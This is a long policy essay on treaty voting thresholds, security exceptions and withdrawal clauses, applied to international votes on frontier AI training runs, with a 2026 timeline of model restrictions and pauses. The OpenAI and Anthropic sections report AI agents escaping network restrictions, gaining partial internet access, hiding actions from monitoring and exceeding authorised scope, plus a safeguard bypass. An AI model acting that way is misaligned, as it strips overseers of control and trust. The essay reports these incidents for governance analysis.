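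Under the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, any party could ask for an inspection to find out whether a nuclear explosion had taken place (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, 2026). A 51-member Executive Council would then have 96 hours to decide, and approval would require at least 30 votes. China wanted a higher threshold than a simple majority, and the negotiators compromised on 30. The table compares this rule with the one for chemical weapons, assuming that all members of both councils can vote.

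| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the council | 41 | 51 |
| Result if nobody votes | Inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
| Votes needed to change that result | 31 against | 30 in favor |
| Smallest group that can secure an inspection | 11 | 30 |
| Smallest group that can prevent one | 31 | 22 |
| Time allowed for a decision | 12 hours | 96 hours |

If each council split as evenly as possible, the chemical weapons inspection would go ahead but the test ban inspection would not. An accused state with a seat on the test ban council could block an inspection if 21 other friendly members abstained. On the chemical weapons council, abstentions would help an inspection go ahead.

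The earlier formula for yes-or-no decisions shows roughly what would justify each rule. The chemical rule, under which 27 percent of the council can secure an inspection, would be best if supporters lost about 2.7 times as much from a refusal as opponents lost from an inspection. The test ban rule, which requires 59 percent, would be best if opponents lost about 1.4 times as much as supporters. Negotiators set these thresholds by bargaining rather than calculation, but the difference is at least understandable. A test ban inspection could cover 1,000 square kilometres and last up to 130 days, so a state with military secrets has more reason to resist it than a chemical inspection.

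Under the test ban treaty, an inspection that has begun continues by default. The inspectors would report on their progress within 25 days and could then continue unless at least 26 members, a majority of the whole council, voted to stop them. The accused state would therefore need more allies to end an inspection than to prevent one. Drilling, which can provide evidence of an underground explosion, would need a separate majority in favor. This seems a good model for AI, where a council could make it fairly hard to begin an intrusive inspection without letting a divided vote end it.

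Nobody knows how well the test ban rule would work, because the council will not exist until the treaty is in force. Governments have nevertheless built most of the monitoring network, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have carried out nuclear test explosions between the treaty's adoption and 2025. The other nuclear powers have thus refrained from testing even though no council could vote to inspect them. They may have done so because they had already tested enough, feared restarting a competition, or expected the network to expose them.

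Under the chemical weapons rule, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it. For secret AI training runs, this has the apparent advantage of leaving less room for delay. A run may take only a few months, and its developer can copy the weights within hours, so a state hiding one gains a lot from extra time. But a government must still be willing to make an accusation, and none has requested a challenge inspection in almost three decades. An AI agreement could avoid this by requiring its staff to inspect whenever chip records or power use passed an agreed limit, unless three quarters of the members voted to stop them.

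## National security as a ground for acting without a vote

The United States is preparing to let companies mine the deep seabed in international waters, citing national security as one reason. Most other countries belong to an organisation that votes on such mining, but the United States never joined. If a group voted on AI training runs, a country that stayed out could likewise act without its approval. A member that lost a vote and then invoked national security could pose a different problem.

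### Approval by default

The International Seabed Authority (ISA) regulates mining on the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created it and declared the minerals there the common heritage of humankind. A company that wants to mine finds a member state to sponsor it and submits a plan. The ISA's 41-member Legal and Technical Commission reviews the plan and makes a recommendation to a council of 36 states.

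If the Commission recommends approval, the Council can reject the plan only by two thirds of the members present and voting, with a majority in each of its chambers. If the Council makes no decision, the plan passes, normally after 60 days. This rule comes from a 1994 agreement that amended the convention, reproduced by ChanRobles Virtual Law Library. If the Commission recommends rejection or makes no recommendation, the plan passes only if the Council votes for it.

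The chambers make rejection harder than the two-thirds rule suggests. The major consumers of the minerals, the largest investors in seabed mining and the major exporters each have a chamber of four states. Developing countries among the other 24 members form the fourth chamber. Opponents need a majority in every chamber, so two supporters in a chamber of four could carry a recommended plan against the other 34 states. Under the earlier formula for yes-or-no decisions, a rule that lets 6 percent of the voters approve a project is best only if a supporter loses 17 times as much from refusal as an opponent loses from approval. That ratio seems hard to justify for mining that could do irreversible damage. The rule makes more sense as a way to assure investors that politics will not block a plan that has passed technical review.

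However, the Council needs consensus to adopt the general rules for commercial mining, and it has not finished them after years of negotiation. By July 2026, 46 countries had called for a moratorium or pause, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). One objector can therefore hold up the rules, even though a small minority can secure approval for an individual mine. Nobody knows how the Council would handle a plan for commercial mining, because no company has submitted one.

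The 1994 changes were partly meant to attract countries that disliked the original terms. Wolfrum (1995) wrote that the new voting rules were necessary to make the seabed regime more widely acceptable. The changes also reserved a seat in the chamber of major consumers for the world's largest economy, the United States. In July 2026 Italy won a seat in that chamber on the understanding that it would give up the seat if the United States joined. With a single ally there, the United States could protect any American plan that the Commission recommended. Even on these terms, the Senate has never approved membership. Generous voting rights may not be enough to attract a country that can act without them.

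### The American order

President Trump claimed a "core national security and economic interest" in seabed minerals in *Executive Order 14285*, signed on 24 April 2025. He said that for defence, infrastructure and energy, the United States needs a supply of minerals such as nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese that foreign adversaries don't control. Another stated aim was to counter China's growing influence over seabed minerals. He told the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to speed up licences and permits for mining in international waters. He also asked for studies of adding the minerals to the national defence stockpile and of sharing the benefits with other countries.

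Security is the reason for this policy but not its legal basis. NOAA holds that mining the deep seabed is a freedom of the high seas if miners show reasonable regard for the interests of other states. It issues licences under a 1980 American law, which Congress meant as an interim measure while countries negotiated the Law of the Sea convention. The United States doesn't need a security exception here because it never promised to accept the ISA's decisions.

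Alberts and Alegría found in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that at least seven companies had filed about a dozen applications since the order. In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico, the areas that companies have requested or already hold under American law are about half the size of those the ISA has allotted. Some overlap with areas the ISA has assigned to contractors or reserved for the benefit of developing countries.

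The most advanced application is from the American subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. In January 2026 NOAA began allowing companies to apply for an exploration licence and a commercial permit together. The subsidiary applied the next day, for about 65,000 square kilometres instead of the 25,000 it had first proposed, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). NOAA found in May that the application met the law's requirements and later certified the exploration part. Certification lets the review continue but doesn't permit any mining. Conservation groups sued on 30 September, arguing that NOAA had withheld documents the public was entitled to see, according to *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) by the Center for Biological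 Diversity, one of the plaintiffs.

On 9 November The Metals Company said it expected NOAA's decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The order had not yet led to a commercial permit for international waters. The American licences still active there were two exploration licences from 1984, held by Lockheed Martin.

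The US government has moved faster in waters it controls. Seas At Risk's *US moves ahead with first deep-sea mining leases* (2026), published on 20 November, reports that the government had just auctioned its first commercial deep-sea mining leases, apparently in the sale off American Samoa planned for the day before. That sale did not bypass the ISA, because the ISA has no vote over the American continental shelf.

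### What members can do to a non-member

A treaty cannot bind a state that has not accepted it, but its members can vote on their own response to what that state does. At the International Seabed Authority's meetings in July 2026, members unanimously reaffirmed the Authority's exclusive right to regulate mining in international waters, and many said that mining outside its system would break international law. The United States, which can attend but not vote, replied that it had not approved any applications.

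Members then considered asking an international court for an advisory opinion. The draft questions were whether the rule against claiming the seabed binds every state, and what members must do to avoid recognising such claims or rights to the minerals. Russia supported the request and China supported it in principle. Many others liked the idea but thought the questions needed more work or wanted the Council to examine them first. The Assembly, in which all members sit, can decide such matters by a two-thirds majority when consensus fails. Instead, it put the matter off until 2027 and asked Malta to coordinate work in the meantime, so countries that agreed on the principle had not yet agreed to ask a court about it or to impose a penalty.

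Some duties may apply to the United States anyway. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that customary law, which binds states without a treaty, requires even a non-member to prevent pollution, take due care and assess environmental effects before mining. He argues that the treaty's requirement for national pollution rules does not bind a non-member but is evidence of what due care means. On this reasoning, an AI group's vote to require certain safety tests could help show that a country outside the group was careless to skip them. Other states would still have to find a court with the power to hear their complaint.

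Members have more direct power over companies. Two subsidiaries of The Metals Company hold ISA exploration contracts, and Greenpeace says data collected under those contracts informed the application to NOAA. In January 2026 the ISA asked 21 contractors to report anything that might breach their obligations. None reported anything, and in May the two subsidiaries challenged the inquiry before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the international court for the law of the sea. On 18 July the Chamber ordered the ISA to give the subsidiaries information about the inquiry and respect due process, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) explains.

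In the same session the Council extended the contract of one of the subsidiaries, a decision Greenpeace had called a key opportunity to respond to unilateral mining. Many members preferred to keep the extension separate from the inquiry, and several said that approval would not affect the inquiry's findings. This was fair to a company that no one had found in breach, but it meant that the Council did not use the threat of losing the contract. Members of an AI group could similarly deny a developer chips, data centers or customers in their countries. To do this quickly, they would need to agree beforehand on what counts as a breach and how a company could answer the charge.

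### The security exception in trade law

Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty now administered by the World Trade Organization (WTO), lets a member break its trade promises without leaving. A member may take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only if the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns arms and military supplies, or occurs "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Governments disagree about whether each member also decides for itself that one of these conditions is met.

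A WTO panel ruled on this for the first time in April 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian goods on their way to Central Asia. Russia replied that the panel had no power to review a security claim, and the United States, which took part as a third party, also argued that such claims were for each member to judge. The panel disagreed and applied three tests:

- Whether an emergency existed was a question of fact for the panel.
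- Russia could define its own essential security interests, but had to do so in good faith. A state must explain itself more fully when the situation is further removed from war.
- The restrictions had to be at least plausible as a way to protect those interests.

Russia passed all three tests. Its relations with Ukraine had deteriorated so badly since 2014 that the panel readily found an emergency. The panel therefore ruled for Russia, despite rejecting its argument about review, and neither side appealed.

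A claim can also fail these tests. In 2020 a panel applied them to a similar clause in the WTO's intellectual property agreement, in a dispute between Qatar and Saudi Arabia. The panel accepted that the countries' broken relations were an emergency and that Saudi Arabia could bar Saudi lawyers from working for a Qatari broadcaster. But it found no connection between Saudi Arabia's security and its failure to prosecute a company that pirated the broadcaster's programs.

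In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, saying that imports threatened national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panels ruled against the United States in December 2022. The panels found that the problems in the metals market, mainly excess production worldwide, were not an emergency in international relations. The American defence secretary had written in 2018 that the armed forces needed only about 3 percent of the country's steel and aluminium production.

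The US trade representative's office responded that the WTO "has no authority to second-guess" how a member deals with threats to its security. It said the United States had held this position for more than 70 years and would keep the tariffs.

The WTO's decision rules helped the United States keep the metals rulings from taking legal effect. A panel's report takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, so the loser cannot block it just by objecting. But the loser can appeal, and appointing appeal judges requires consensus. The United States had refused to approve new judges, so since December 2019 there have been too few to hear a case. When it appealed against the metals rulings in January 2023, nobody could hear the appeal, and the rulings were left in limbo. A reviewing body for AI would have the same weakness if one state could block the appointment of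 its judges.

A government that rejects review of steel tariffs is unlikely to accept review of an AI model that its intelligence agencies want. But the United States defended itself in the metals cases even though it denied that the panels had the authority to decide them. Review might still expose a weak security claim and help other members justify a response.

### Leaving instead of claiming an exception

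In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, all but five of the members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Under Article X, a member may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". It must explain those events and give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice, but it doesn't need a court or a vote to approve its explanation.

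North Korea first announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, after the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea blamed the agency's conduct and American military exercises. The Security Council asked it to reconsider, by a vote of 13 to 0 with China and Pakistan abstaining, and North Korea suspended the withdrawal one day before it took effect. On 10 January 2003 it revived the 1993 notice and said that only one day of the notice period remained. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Council then demanded that it retract the withdrawal, which it has not done. The treaty's members have never agreed on whether it legally left.

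The notice period was supposed to give other states time to respond, so a suspended notice should start again from the beginning. Three months could also be too short for AI. A state could buy chips and prepare a training run while still a member, then give notice and have the model a few months after leaving. A longer notice period would help, with inspections and the ban on unapproved runs remaining in force throughout. An obligation to return chips supplied by other members would also help. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged countries to put a similar condition on nuclear exports, so that the supplier could take back its equipment if the buyer left the treaty.

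Withdrawal does have one advantage over an exception. Under the compliance condition set out earlier, a state loses more by withdrawing to avoid a vote, because it gives up the benefits of membership that it would keep if it invoked an exception. That loss is unlikely to deter a government that expects a lasting lead in AI. Other members would also lose access to that country's laboratories when they most needed it.

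A state can withdraw from a treaty without cheating. The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. It gave the required six months' notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002. Russia called this a mistake but could not contest the national security claim before any tribunal. Complying with a withdrawal clause gives other states time to prepare but doesn't make the action itself any safer for them.

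### What AI laws leave out

The two main European agreements on AI have security exemptions that differ in breadth. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems offered or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Article 2(3)), whether a ministry or a private company does the work. The Act also leaves national security to the member states.

The exemption mentions AI systems, the finished products, but not the general-purpose models behind them, so its effect on a large model supplied only to an army is less clear. The Act's duties for large models, such as testing and reporting serious incidents, apply to models on the EU market. A model that a government trained and kept for its own military would normally not be covered, however many FLOP its training used. Even for civilian models, developers don't need the EU's permission to begin a training run.

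Under recital 24, an explanatory passage in the Act, the exemption depends on how people use a system. A system offered for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act. A military system that someone later puts to civilian use must comply from then on. If an army adopts a civilian system, the system is exempt for that use.

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024 to countries inside and outside Europe, does not require a party to apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests" (Article 3(2)). Those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention also excludes national defence entirely (Article 3(4)) and exempts most research and development before a system's release.

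The convention's "related to" is much easier to satisfy than the EU's "exclusively". Almost any frontier model that can find software flaws is related to national security, since a government could use it to protect its own networks. A state could therefore claim an exemption for such a run under the convention even if nearly all of the model's eventual users were civilians. To claim one under the EU's wording, it would have to keep the model from civilian customers and give up the revenue, which might discourage false claims. But a model that a state reserves for its armed forces could be among the most dangerous, and the EU's wording would exempt it.

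Neither wording works well for a vote on training, because a model is trained before it is used. The same weights can support a public service and a restricted version with fewer safeguards, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. A government could truthfully call a run military when it began and then sell the model a year later. An exemption for separate facilities would be easier to check. Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, had a similar exemption that let members build separate systems solely for national security. But a military data center could still produce a model that escapes human control or is stolen. An AI agreement could require a vote on every run above a certain size, whatever its purpose, and allow security exemptions only for how a state uses the finished model.

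### Three ways to judge a claim

If states insist on an exception for training runs as well, they have to decide who judges the claims. The simplest design lets each state judge its own. This may be the only design that the United States and China would accept. It also works quickly in an emergency and reveals no secrets. Trade offers some encouragement. For decades governments seldom invoked Article XXI, perhaps because each feared that others would copy it. But trade continues every day, so countries have many chances to retaliate. With AI, a state might need the exception only once, so the fear of retaliation might not restrain it. The voting rule would then govern only the runs that governments were willing to give up.

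A self-judging clause could at least require a state that invokes it to publish its reasons, accept safety inspections and give up some benefits of membership until the run ends. These requirements would discourage frivolous claims without anyone having to rule on them.

Under the second design, a panel would review whether the government acted in good faith, as in the Russian and Saudi cases. It would ask whether a threat existed and whether the run was a plausible response, but it would not decide how much security the country needed. Small states would get some protection from flimsy claims, and a government with a strong case would not depend on its rivals' votes.

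However, sincerity doesn't make a training run safe. Suppose five governments assess the same foreign threat and the most alarmed one starts a dangerous run to counter it. The panel would approve the run because that government is acting in good faith, even if the government had greatly overestimated the threat. This is the unilateralist's curse again. To prevent it, the panel would need a second test that compares the danger to the country with the danger the run poses to everyone else.

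Rulings can also be slow. The Russian case took about two years after the WTO set up the panel, and the metals cases took about four. Courts can move faster when they only have to preserve the situation until they rule, as when the Seabed Disputes Chamber issued its orders about seven weeks after receiving the request. A panel for AI would need a default rule on whether a training run could continue while the case was pending. If it could, the developer might finish before the ruling, but if it had to stop, a rival could gain months by filing a weak objection.

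Under the third design, a supermajority of members must accept the claim. Unlike a good-faith panel, the members can consider the danger to themselves. But if approving a run and accepting a security claim both require seven of ten votes, the exception adds very little, because a state that can find seven votes for its claim can probably find seven for the run. The exception matters only if accepting a claim requires fewer votes than approving a run, or if a claim stands unless seven members reject it.

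Members may also vote according to their alliances. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained to the other GATT members about American export controls, which the United States defended as security measures. The members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1, with three abstentions. The Cold War had begun and most of the voters were friendly to the United States, so the margin is weak evidence about the merits of the American claim. China would have good reason to fear such a vote in a group made up mainly of American allies, and the United States could fear one in a group that gave every country one vote.

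### Secret evidence

All three designs are harder to operate when the evidence is secret. A government may know from a spy or an intercepted message that a rival is building a dangerous model, and showing the evidence could expose the source. Article XXI(a) of the GATT lets a member withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests, so a panel can ask for that information but cannot force the member to reveal it.

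Russia avoided this problem in 2019 by relying on public facts. It disclosed no intelligence and described the emergency only in outline, as a crisis with Ukraine that had begun in 2014 and led other countries to impose sanctions. Public facts will be less useful if the threat is a secret AI training run, and a government with a genuine claim may then look the same as one that is bluffing.

Withholding evidence can have a large effect on a vote. Suppose ten members judge a security claim honestly and independently, and each is right 90 percent of the time if it sees all the evidence. Withholding evidence might reduce this to 70 or 60 percent. The table shows how often a claim would succeed under the two defaults.

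| Each member is right | Seven must accept: genuine claim | Seven must accept: false claim | Seven must reject: genuine claim | Seven must reject: false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 99% | under 0.01% | over 99.9% | 1% |
| 70% of the time | 65% | 1% | 99% | 35% |
| 60% of the time | 38% | 5% | 95% | 62% |

The default hardly matters when the evidence is good. When it is poor, requiring seven votes to accept a claim blocks most genuine claims, and requiring seven to reject one lets most false claims through. Real votes would probably be less reliable than these figures indicate, because all the members would see the same edited file and some would be rivals of the state that wrote it.

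A small group of experts with security clearances could see more of the evidence than the full membership. The claiming state could approve them from a list agreed in advance, and they would report only whether the evidence supported the claim. This might work among allies who already share intelligence, but the United States would probably not show a Chinese expert how it had learned about a Chinese data center. If only experts from friendly states could see the evidence, the other members would have little reason to trust their report.

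A state could instead deposit a sealed file before the run and agree to open it after, say, ten years. The seal would prevent the state from inventing a better reason later. But the penalty for a false claim would come long after the benefit and might fall on a different government. With an annual discount factor δ of 0.9, a penalty ten years away has only about 35 percent of the weight of an immediate one.

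Evidence about the run is easier to share than evidence about the threat. Inspectors can check how much computing power the run uses, whether the developer has secured the weights and how the model performs on dangerous tasks, all without learning which intelligence report prompted the run. Some results would also be sensitive, particularly for a cyber weapon, so inspectors might report only whether the model had passed. The members could let the state keep its reasons secret if the run passed these checks. They would still have to decide what to do if it failed, because a government that truly believed it was in danger might want to continue anyway.

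## Frontier training runs and releases in 2026

In 2026, AI companies made most decisions about whether to train, release or withdraw frontier models. The US government made some, by order or request, and no group of governments voted on any. The table lists the main cases.

| 2026 | What the developer did | What the US government did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners | No public order | Cyber risk |
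| 12–30 June | Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Barred foreign nationals from using them | National security |
| Early September | OpenAI restricted the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra | No public order | Cyber risk |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | No public order | A research model had reached the internet |
| Late September | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No public order | Results of internal safety tests |

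### Choosing who gets a model

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, then its most capable cybersecurity model, to a handful of partners in a program called Project Glasswing. OpenAI had a similar program called Daybreak. At first the companies chose the members themselves and often included large business customers, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The partners had time to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had an equally good tool. Foreign governments had no formal say in which organisations got this head start.

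The White House became more involved over the summer. A June executive order invited developers to let national security agencies examine their most cyber-capable models during a 30-day window. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that by mid-July officials had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 and were dictating who could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the White House approved companies' releases.

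The administration finalised a framework for the voluntary tests in August but kept it secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in October, when Conner called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the members of a voting group could not test an American model before voting on it.

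### The June order

Anthropic received the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required the company to stop all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using the two models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Americans could still legally use the models, but Anthropic disabled both for everyone to make sure it complied.

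The administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the export controls. Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 had found a way around its safeguards that gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Two weeks later the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, as Fortune (2026) reported. It then lifted the remaining restrictions, and customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks, according to DW.

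One government had closed a worldwide service within hours and reopened it on terms it negotiated alone. The order restricted only foreigners, and the first firms to regain access were American. If the workaround was as serious as the administration said, a group of states might well have voted to suspend the models too, but members other than the United States would have wanted their own hospitals and banks to be among the first to regain access.

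The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls to keep foreign nationals from accessing frontier models. Other governments have no comparable power over an American company. A group of states that voted to suspend an American model worldwide would depend on the United States to carry out the decision.

### OpenAI's restrictions and pauses

In early September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the highest level on its own cyber-risk scale and one that none of its earlier models had received. It limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported. Later that month it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal.

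Between these two decisions, OpenAI stopped training its strongest models because a research model had exploited a mistake in the system's setup and got partial access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI set teams of AI agents to look for other ways out, repaired the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had also paused part of its training for two weeks during the summer.

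In each case OpenAI set the standard, judged whether it had met that standard and decided what to do next. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed its internal systems. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A council deciding whether training could resume would need someone to check such fixes, because its members would otherwise have to rely on the company's word when they voted.

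A council would also need to hear about problems early enough. Some of OpenAI's agents got round network restrictions between May and July. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Because of that delay, even a council able to vote within an hour would have acted about two months late.

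Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that stock exchanges halt trading when prices move by an amount fixed in advance, so nobody has to make the decision in a panic. An AI agreement could do the same for training runs. Its members would vote beforehand on a list of events that automatically suspend a run, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to an outside system. After a suspension, they would vote only on whether to restart the run.

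The length of a suspension would matter a great deal to the host state. If the American lead over open-weight competitors was about four months, as Mozilla estimated, OpenAI's pause used up about a tenth of it. The International Seabed Authority's council normally has 60 days to act on a mining plan, and a procedure that slow would use up half of the lead.

### Amodei's case and Trump's answer

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must improve frontier models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details still needed work. Others in the industry thought companies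 should focus on better engineering instead of slowing down.

The argument for doing this together is that a company can slow its own work but not its competitors'. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a company that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. The claim about safety seems slightly too strong, because a pause by the leader could still gain some time. In the free-driver model, if the keenest actor drops out, the next keenest sets the level, so the pause gains at most the length of the leader's lead, which for AI in 2026 was probably a few months.

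The race also differs from Weitzman's model because coordination is more valuable. In the model, a country that wants less geoengineering than the world is getting contributes nothing, whereas an AI company that would prefer a slower pace still speeds up because it expects to lose customers or influence if it falls behind. If every developer slowed down at once, none would have to give up its position relative to the others, though some of their revenue would come later.

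Amodei wrote that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how much democracies can slow down, and that higher forms of global agreement are unlikely. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to inspections of each other's missile sites. That agreement is a fair precedent for inspection, but it gave neither side a vote on the other's missile program.

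Their own proposal starts with a step a company can take alone, publishing who has the authority to stop a model and how long its checks take compared with building one. They cite rocket launches, where the team asks every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the launch. This unanimity rule works for a launch team because its members have the same goal and can usually try again soon. Among rival states, it would let any member delay a competitor's training run for as long as it liked.

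President Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. He also called for great care with AI's bad aspects, though he thought the technology almost entirely good, according to the longer quotation in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. He therefore rejects the kind of international control that a vote to stop an American training run would impose, and an agreement on frontier models would achieve little without the United States.

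### What governments have agreed

None of the main arrangements that governments set up or worked through in 2026 can bind a state or a developer by vote.

The White House accord of 29 September is a voluntary agreement between the Trump administration and six American companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the teams doing the checks. Trump called it morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

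At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to Reuters. They promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then. These committees might restrain their own companies, but they answer to those companies' boards, not to other governments. The government's AI task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, also has the job of keeping America ahead in AI, so it may not want the committees to stop much.

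The United States and China announced an AI dialogue in September, along with a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The American text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for the technology, while the Chinese text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both texts describe its purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits.

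US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

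In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. A voting agreement would need the same reporting rules, so setting up the channel could help prepare for one, even though the channel isn't used to make decisions.

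Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He did not describe any way to check this. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi called for the two countries to guard against safety risks together and keep AI under human control.

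Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China objected. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said China was close enough to the United States in AI to believe it could catch up. That belief would also make China reluctant to accept a vote that might freeze the American lead.

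The UN General Assembly has established an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In a brief published on 21 September, the panel concluded that people's success in stopping the incidents at OpenAI does not guarantee that they could control more capable systems. The panel can assess evidence and set out options, but it cannot order anyone to stop a training run. Governments could use its findings in a vote, though their judgements would then rely on the same source.

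### Four acts, four different problems

In Weitzman's model of geoengineering, acting is nearly free, everyone experiences the same level of geoengineering, nobody can undo it, and no country gains just because another loses. How well these assumptions fit AI depends on what a state is doing or permitting. The table compares four acts, and several entries are rough judgements.

| | Training run | Controlled service | Published weights | Secret government use |
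|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Probably billions of dollars, usually paid by the developer | Running costs, offset by revenue | Almost nothing once the model exists | Low if the state already has the model |
| States that could do it at or near the frontier | The United States and probably China | The same two | The same two, and any state that obtains the weights | The same two, and many more once weights are public |
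| Can other states see it? | They can see large data centers, but not always the run | Usually | Yes | Rarely |
| Can anyone undo it? | Partly, while the weights are secure | Access can end within hours | No | Only the state itself can stop |
| Gain over rivals | Large | Moderate | Usually small | Potentially large |

### Training runs

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) predicted that frontier training runs would soon cost billions of dollars each, and later tens of billions. Developers rarely publish the cost of a single run, but they have committed large sums to computing. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, The Information estimated that the computing agreements Anthropic made in the eleven months to August 2026 were worth up to 517 billion dollars. Much of that is for future years, and it presumably pays for running models as well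 as training them.

The host government doesn't pay this bill. Suppose a run would bring a gain G to the host country and do harm H, spread evenly over the world's population. If the host has a share s of that population and counts only its own people, it permits the run whenever

G > sH

The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so it would permit a run whose worldwide harm was up to 25 times its gain. For China, with about 17 percent, the limit would be about 6 times. A group of states with 60 percent of the world's people that weighed all its members' losses would permit harm of at most 1.7 times the gain. Real harms would be less evenly spread. Cyberattacks, for example, might hurt rich countries more because they depend more on computers, which would give the United States more reason for caution than this calculation implies.

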